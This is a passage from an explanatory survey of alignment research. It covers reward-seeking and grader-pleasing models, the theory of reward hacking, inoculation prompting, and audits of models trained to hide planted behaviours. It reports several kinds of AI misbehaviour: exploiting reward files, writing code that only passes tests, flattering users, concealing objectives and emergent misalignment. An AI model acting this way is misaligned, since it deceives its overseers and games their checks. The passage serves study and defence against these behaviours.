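To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known dispositions. They instructed GPT-OSS 120b to act for users, the grader or the leadership in situations where the three parties' preferences differed. They kept the runs in which it did so, removed the instruction from its written reasoning, and fine-tuned a copy on the result. On short Python tasks, the measured gap always favoured the party the model had learned to please. For instance, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

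The other three tests gave the right result for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original GPT-OSS already favoured the grader and its user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. That version's gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method is better at detecting a change than at identifying whom a model ultimately serves.

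The method did better on two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Redwood started from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, as Yudelson and Ivanov had. Reward-hacking training raised the average gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS more strongly.

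The evidence for a rise during training still comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the setup may have been poor, which Højmark and colleagues warn could explain a null result on a new model. They had to adjust their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

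### Why a general strategy might win

Reward-seeking could spread for the same reason that a loophole spreads in a genetic algorithm. Redwood Research argues that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that how likely the pattern was at the start also matters.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of this from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They arrive at the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

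change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with the growth factor / average growth factor

Here the growth factor is the number by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers score above average, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.8. If 60% of the better answers and 40% of the worse ones sound overconfident, the share of overconfident answers rises from 50% to 52% in one step. The share rises because overconfidence is more common in the answers that scored well, even if it did nothing to raise their scores. In tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in traits.

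The equation describes a trait's progress from one step to the next, but the final result also depends on where training starts. Geodesic, a research group, studied this with a toy model that chooses among three behaviours. At each step, training changes the model's preference for a behaviour in proportion to

probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose two behaviours each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while a third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3. The first behaviour gets a push of 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 and the second gets only 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, although they are equally good. The more common one therefore pulls further ahead and eventually dominates. If they start out equally common, whichever the model samples more in the first few steps tends to dominate.

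The two behaviours could also be two motives for the same action, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score. If both motives lead to the same answers in training, they earn the same reward, and the one that was more common at the start becomes dominant. The training scores wouldn't show which one it was.

The outcome changes when a hack earns more reward than honest solutions. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always works. If the hack is rare at first, honest solutions increase faster because the model tries them much more often. Once the model solves nearly every task it can honestly, the hack's 0.2 advantage in reward starts to matter, and with enough training the hack replaces the honest solutions.

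Geodesic's model has only one task, so it can't explain why reward-seeking in particular would spread. A blog post called *Physics of RL* extends the idea to many training environments. In each one, a model can succeed through a local skill or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Practice in one environment also helps somewhat in the others. If all environments are equally similar, and practice in another environment is worth a fraction *k* of practice in this one, then *N* environments multiply the speed of learning by

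1 + *k*(*N* − 1)

Suppose *k* is 0.2 for reasoning about the grader, which is useful almost everywhere, and 0.01 for a local skill. With 51 environments, reasoning about the grader improves 11 times as fast as it would in a single environment, and the local skill only 1.5 times as fast. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking took over once there were enough different environments. The less common it was at the start, the more environments it took.

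This outcome depends on assuming that each answer is either reward-seeking or not, that practising one approach doesn't improve the other, that help from different environments simply adds up, and that both approaches can eventually earn full marks. Reasoning about the grader must also start with an average advantage and carry over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The post describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic. A commenter on it also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader, so varied training would favour useful general skills as well.

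Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several training pipelines. Arguments about these pressures have mostly been qualitative, and measurements would let researchers test and compare them.

*Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking. If so, varying the training, which fixed the coin agent, could backfire. Moving the coin worked because running right then stopped earning rewards. A strategy of pleasing the grader would still earn rewards in new environments, because each of them has a grader too.

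Yudelson and Ivanov's models don't fit this hypothesis well. They trained on many different hacks, so a general drive to find out what earned rewards would have helped them. Yet in unfamiliar environments they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up. In a maze task, both models could access the file that contained the reward function, but most of the time neither looked very hard for it. On the few occasions when a model found the file, the model exploited it.

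## Can better objectives and training data remove the flaws in advance?

Designers can seldom write a reward that a system can't exploit, because they can seldom score exactly what they want. Instead they score a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide once someone optimises it. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

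### When is a reward safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the problem precise. They compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, by the total reward that each earns on average. A proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

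Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If it gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one cleaning plan above another that is worth more to the owner, even though it ignores the kitchen.

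This changes if the robot can act at random. Consider three of its policies under the second proxy:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |

No two of these conflict. But suppose the robot cleans both the attic and the kitchen 75% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Its average proxy reward is 0.75 and its average true reward is 1.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the rewards are hackable.

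A similar mixture exists for almost any pair of rewards. If two rewards are unhackable, they must share a best policy and a worst one. Among the three policies above, cleaning the attic is 100% of the way from worst to best by the proxy, but only 50% by the true reward. Any mixture of the best and worst policies between 50% and 100%, such as 75%, is worse than cleaning the attic by the proxy but better by the true reward. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

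Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for stochastic policies, which make a fresh random choice at each step. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but designers can't use the theorem to recognise it without knowing the true reward.

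A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the proxy and the true reward conflict. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts even a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

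The theorem implies that a reward for a narrow task can be unsafe even if its only flaw is that it leaves things out. A reward for reaching a desk, for example, is hackable relative to everything else people care about, including the vase on the way. Early success does not show that a reward is safe either. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

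### Why closing loopholes doesn't show that none remain

Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5, the attic 1 and a cupboard 0.2, but the robot earns one point for each. The owner notices that the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points, worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen (1 point, worth 3), and raises the kitchen's reward to 2.5 points. The kitchen now earns more than those two rooms together. But the robot can earn 3 points by cleaning the attic, bedroom and cupboard, which is worth only 2.7 to the owner, less than cleaning the kitchen.

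Each repair settles only the comparisons that someone has thought to make. A house with 20 rooms has more than a million cleaning plans, which makes about 550 billion pairs to compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable, but only relative to two policies: the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. The proof is a useful check on the policy that training is meant to reach, but it doesn't cover the policies that training may pass through or get stuck on.

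### What correcting the data fixes

A designer who knows that a correlation is false can break it by adding counterexamples. A single mismatched example was enough to stop the shape-and-colour model from using colour, but that model had only one wrong feature to use.

Suppose that each object also has a texture number, which is always twice its shape number. The training data are now (1, 3, 2) with the label +1 and (−1, −3, −2) with the label −1. The designer suspects colour and adds (1, −3, 2) with the label +1. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent ends at the following weights:

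| Training data | Shape weight | Colour weight | Texture weight | Output on (1, 3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| With the added example | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The added example removes the model's reliance on colour but almost triples the texture weight. The last column gives the output for an object with an unusual texture, where the right answer is positive. The original model used colour to get this right, but the corrected model gets it wrong. Adding (1, 3, −2) with the label +1 would leave only the intended rule, but the designer would first have to think of texture, just as the X-ray researchers would have had to think of the different scanners.

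Developers can also remove bad examples or dilute them with good ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how much of a 6,000-example training set must be clean to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow from narrow bad training. Misalignment appeared only once the share of malicious examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, a pattern of activity inside the model linked to misalignment appeared with 5% bad data, when the model's answers still looked fine.

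A model's answers can look fine because testers haven't asked the questions that would reveal a flaw. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

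They found a stronger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 good examples, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the formatting instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

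Training data can pass a safety screen and still teach misalignment, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026.

### An algorithm that can refuse to answer

Even accurate, balanced data and a sensible objective can produce a rule that nobody wants. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes an employer who predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The applicants come from two equally large groups, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1. A résumé's quality equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise.

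With the amount of noise in their example, the prediction with the lowest squared error is two-thirds of the résumé's quality. The average prediction is therefore 0.67 for the first group, 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for the second, 0.33 too high. The program never receives the applicant's group as an input, and even infinite data would produce the same rule. The unfairness comes from minimising squared error, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average.

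Thomas and colleagues propose that the user should define the undesirable behaviour separately from the objective. The user supplies a measure *g*, which is positive when a rule's behaviour is unacceptable, and a small probability δ. The algorithm must then guarantee that

probability of returning a rule with *g* > 0 ≤ δ

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their basic version has three steps:

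1. It uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate rule that predicts well and seems likely to pass the test.
2. It uses the other 80% to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
3. If the bound is within the user's limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics:

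measured average + *b* × √(ln(1/δ) / (2*m*))

Here *m* is the number of held-out measurements and *b* is the width of the range each must fall in. Suppose a rule either harms a person or doesn't, so *b* = 1. The user wants at most 5% of people harmed, with δ = 0.05. With 1,000 held-out cases, the second term is 3.9 percentage points. A candidate that harms 1% of the test cases has an upper bound of 4.9%, so the algorithm returns it. One that harms 2% has an upper bound of 5.9%, so the algorithm returns no solution. With only 100 cases, the second term is 12.2 points, and even a candidate with no observed harm would fail.

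The bound assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same population as future cases, and that the user knows the range of possible values. Because the bound needs so much data, Thomas and colleagues also offer a version based on Student's t-test, which uses the measured spread of the values instead of their range. This version needs fewer cases, but its guarantee is only approximate because it assumes that the average follows a bell curve.

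They used the t-test version to predict the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The t-test version kept the gap between the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

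The guarantee is about the algorithm. In the example with 1,000 cases, δ = 0.05 means the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a rule that harms more than 5% of people. An acceptable rule may still harm some. Each new candidate also needs fresh held-out cases. If a developer keeps testing candidates on the same cases, and each unacceptable one has a 5% chance of passing, about one in twenty of those will pass by chance. Returning no solution is only practical if there is a fallback, such as the patient's existing treatment.

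Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude from their method's scope undesirable behaviours "that the user never considered". Even the right definition of harm can fail to prevent it if conditions change, as they did when Pomerleau's Humvee reached the bridge.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers sometimes know that their data teach something unwanted, but it is impractical to fix every example. In 2025, two teams independently found a remedy called inoculation prompting. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts during training, then left it out when they used the model.

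For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

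Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, but every training review that mentioned the ambience had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a lower one. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Instructions that described the false correlation worked well, and the best recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

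Small changes in wording can also matter. In a task where the model learned to flatter users, telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better the more strongly they produced the bad behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions, so choosing instructions by this measure failed.

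The instruction doesn't always have to name the exact flaw. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause broad misalignment, and it greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. One dataset contained nothing worse than unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. An instruction that mentioned an unusual token in the prompt, without identifying it, was enough to protect against a backdoor. However, an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but left out the unwanted behaviour did not work.

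#### The behaviour can come back

Inoculation seems to restrict a behaviour to certain prompts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that normally leads it to identify as Adolf Hitler when a prompt asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers when this instruction was left out, but the rate was close to 100% when it was put back. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to identify as Hitler in many cases.

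The same study qualifies an earlier finding that models trained to supply insecure code for a computer security class did not seem to become broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. With GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

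Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, reduced the problem. After GPT-4.1 had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers if the model had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Similar but harmless instructions no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. When the test was repeated with two other models, training on their own answers helped only one of them.

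Later work has found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks bad data with an invented token at an earlier stage of training. In its tests, every prompt containing a cue related to the token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that bring a behaviour back most strongly are those the model represents internally as most similar to the original instruction. This could help testers choose prompts if they know the original instruction.

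### Does the designer have to foresee the flaw?

All of these methods require the designer to know something about the flaw in advance. The owner of the cleaning robot has to notice the cupboard, the user of a Seldonian algorithm has to define *g*, and Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of inoculation that the unwanted behaviour must be known beforehand. Tan and colleagues found that a general description was sometimes enough, but the designer still had to suspect malice or a backdoor. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that a finite amount of feedback can't guarantee that a model learns the intended objective, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

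One reply is that developers may not need a list of flaws if they can teach good behaviour broadly enough. Training on insecure code can make a model behave worse in many unrelated areas, so training on good behaviour might produce similarly broad improvements.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in a 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the answers. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant should withdraw the claim.

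These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone. They also trained a version whose 5% came only from health conversations, and tested it on other subjects.

| Training | Tests | Better than the comparison model | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
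|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

None of the tests came from the new training data. The improvement from health conversations is the more surprising result because it extended to reward hacking in programming. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the score for avoiding hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large improvement but still far from solving the problem.

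The reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of them. Part of the change was that the model refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

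The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on data from real use, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The new model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not rule out the possibility that the model recognised the tests.

They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether its good behaviour would last. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. This is promising, but the comparison model had not had the standard training either, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

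The study is good evidence that developers don't have to foresee every situation in which a model might deceive someone or cheat, but weaker evidence that they don't have to foresee the kind of flaw. This is because the researchers chose the 15 traits from well-known concerns about AI, such as dishonesty, exploiting loopholes and seeking power, and many of the tests measure the same concerns. A model can also have flaws that have little to do with its character. For example, rewarding honesty and caution would not have taught the X-ray network to ignore which hospital a patient came from.

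## Would readable models, or a look inside the network, settle what was learned?

Designers who can't foresee every flaw could look for flaws after training by reading the rule the system learned. The simplest way is to use a kind of model that people can read. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with an imaginary bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten people with apparently equal qualifications apply, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

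Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it discriminates. With a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The approval statistics would show the discrimination with any of these methods, but a readable model also reveals the cause, which the bank needs to know before it can fix the problem.

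### How a program grows a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. To grow one, a program tries every question it could ask first and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes in the training data. A common measure of how mixed a group still is, called Gini impurity, is

impurity = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the group that repaid. The impurity is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if half repaid and half didn't. Suppose the bank has records of 100 loans, of which 50 were repaid, and the program is comparing two questions:

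| Question | People who answer yes | People who answer no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 30,000? | 60, of whom 45 repaid | 40, of whom 5 repaid | 0.31 |
| Ever lived in a poor area? | 50, of whom 5 repaid | 50, of whom 45 repaid | 0.18 |

The program picks the question about the area, then picks a question for each of the two resulting groups in the same way. It stops dividing a group when it is uniform or too small. Anyone who prints the tree will see the applicant's old address at the top.

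A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect related variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An auditor can see which variables feed into the recommendation and calculate how the probability of approval changes with the address.

A tree can still learn the wrong rule. In the shape-and-colour data, "Is shape above zero?" and "Is colour above zero?" both separate the examples perfectly, so both have an impurity of 0. A simple program keeps whichever of two equal questions it tried first, and the order of the columns decides what the tree learns. If colour comes first, the tree gets the mismatched object (1, −3) wrong, and no step in growing it was random. (The larger colour numbers, which gave colour an advantage under gradient descent, make no difference here, because a tree depends only on how the values are ordered.)

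But this tree consists of one question about colour. A designer who wanted shape can see the mistake by reading the tree, without first suspecting colour and making a mismatched object to test it. The designers of the coin agent couldn't read their agent this way, so they had to think of moving the coin.

But the reader still has to recognise the flaw. The mortgage tree doesn't mention race, so the auditor has to know who used to live in which areas. A tree that split on the X-ray scanner's manufacturer might have seemed harmless to anyone who didn't know that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used different scanners.

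### Do readable models give up accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She objected in particular to training a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box, and wherever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong.

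Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use. Anyone can read them and object to how they treat young men, which is much harder with a secret formula. Rudin argues more generally that underspecification can be an advantage, because if many different rules fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read.

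The older view, which MIRI's survey quotes from Nusser, is that the methods that predict best are usually hard to interpret, and the readable ones usually predict less well. Which view is right depends largely on the data. When the data form a table whose columns already mean something, such as income or blood pressure, a small readable model often predicts nearly as well as the best available. Even there, some of the most accurate methods combine hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to take in at once. For photographs, speech and open-ended text, no readable model comes close to a neural network's accuracy. A tree could test whether the 4,017th pixel is brighter than some threshold, but reading that test would tell an auditor very little.

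In the MIRI survey, Muehlhauser questions how far the choice of method determines whether people can read a system. A system of 200 logical rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but he asks whether that would still hold with 100,000 of each. He adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of variables that match no human concept may be as opaque as a large neural network. An auditor could at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something, but one reader replied in an online discussion of the survey that this assumes some variable corresponds exactly to what the auditor means, and that the auditor knows which one. Muehlhauser also asks whether calling a system logical or Bayesian reliably predicts how transparent it is, since either kind can in principle express a probabilistic model of the world. Finally, he asks how much a system's transparency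 depends on its display, and mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because of an unclear display on a warship.

Reading a program can reveal faults that testing misses. Another reader gave the example of quicksort, a method that sorts a list by picking one item, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeating this on both parts. Quicksort is fast on random lists, so it would pass a test on a thousand of them. But someone who reads the code can construct a list that makes it very slow. If the program always picks the first item, for instance, a list of 1,000 numbers already in order takes 499,500 comparisons, compared with about 11,000 for a typical list.

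Readable code can also mislead its reviewers. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that the names in a program suggest what each part is for, so reviewers may overlook what else it does. A more basic problem is that designers may not foresee the circumstances in which a hand-written system will operate. The survey quotes a 1993 paper by John Fox, who warned that the usual safety methods all rely on designers to predict these circumstances, which he considered unrealistic. A readable rule can be as wrong as a learned one if nobody has checked it against the circumstances it will meet.

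### Extracting features from a network

Since no readable model can replace a large language model, researchers try to read the network itself. They can record its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. For example, suppose a layer with two units represents grass as (1, 0), a bridge as (0, 1) and rain as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is active for both grass and rain, so an observer can't tell from that unit alone which is present.

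A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations into a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. As *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, the list can be longer than the original list of activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the loss that training minimises:

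squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the autoencoder has a feature for each of the three concepts. It could rebuild (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of grass plus 0.8 of a bridge, which adds 1.4λ to the loss. It could also use rain alone at a strength of 1, which adds only λ. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so training favours the second description, which is the true one in this example. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance, which makes the method attractive for finding lessons that nobody thought of.

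The features are unlabelled, so researchers, or a language model they use, guess what each one means from the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can then test whether the network uses a feature by suppressing or strengthening it and observing what changes, much as Thompson held the cells of his evolved circuit constant one by one. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) applies this method to several models at once, linking differences in their behaviour to particular features and then testing the links by intervention.

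This second step matters because a network may represent something without relying on it. Finding a feature that represents the hospital in an X-ray network would not prove that the diagnosis depended on the hospital. If suppressing the feature changed the diagnosis, that would be much closer to the direct observation that Zech and colleagues lacked.

An autoencoder doesn't give a complete list of what a network has learned. It usually rebuilds the activations only approximately, and whatever it leaves out goes unexamined. Leaving out a concept that rarely comes up in its training data also adds very little to the average error, so the autoencoder may not learn a feature for it. It may therefore miss a rule that applies only in unusual situations.

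### Audits with a planted flaw

Researchers test such tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

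Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They started with a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

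The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts with each combination of target model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
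| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the first words of the answer fixed | 51.6% |

The three best tools examine only the model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Pushing the activations towards honesty made results worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator then pursued them. Tools that use a model's internals helped on average with the easiest group of models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

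Features clearly helped in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the output-only tools.

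In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator didn't use this clue. It kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't guess the behaviour. Some of these failures may come from using a small model as the investigator, and a better one might have recognised the clue.

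These results could also overstate how easy it is to find real flaws. The investigator knew there was something to find, and each behaviour came from narrow extra training, which tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in May 2026 that auditors can usually find hidden goals that someone has planted and that the model is aware of. He added that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what future models will require.

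#### What a clean audit is worth

Finding a flaw is stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models have a certain kind of flaw, and an audit flags half of the flawed models and 5% of the other 800. Of the 140 flagged models, 100 have the flaw, so a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 71%. Of the 860 models with a clean result, 100 still have the flaw, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 12%.

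The average success rate for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench* was 22.2%. If the audit in this example detected flaws at that rate, a clean result would lower the probability only to 17%. The example's false-alarm rate is a guess, because all 56 models in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. An auditor can still check a suspicious feature by suppressing it or by asking the model more questions, but has nothing specific to check after a clean result.

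A search that finds nothing is more informative when it looks for one known thing. Trinh and Nguyen looked for a representation of the coin inside the agent that ran right, and its apparent absence was good evidence about what the agent had learned. They knew to look for the coin because the agent had already ignored it. An auditor who wants to rule out all unintended lessons has no list of what to look for.

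Developers are nevertheless beginning to let outsiders look inside their models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi. This could catch flaws as they develop, when researchers can compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

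### Reading what a model writes to itself

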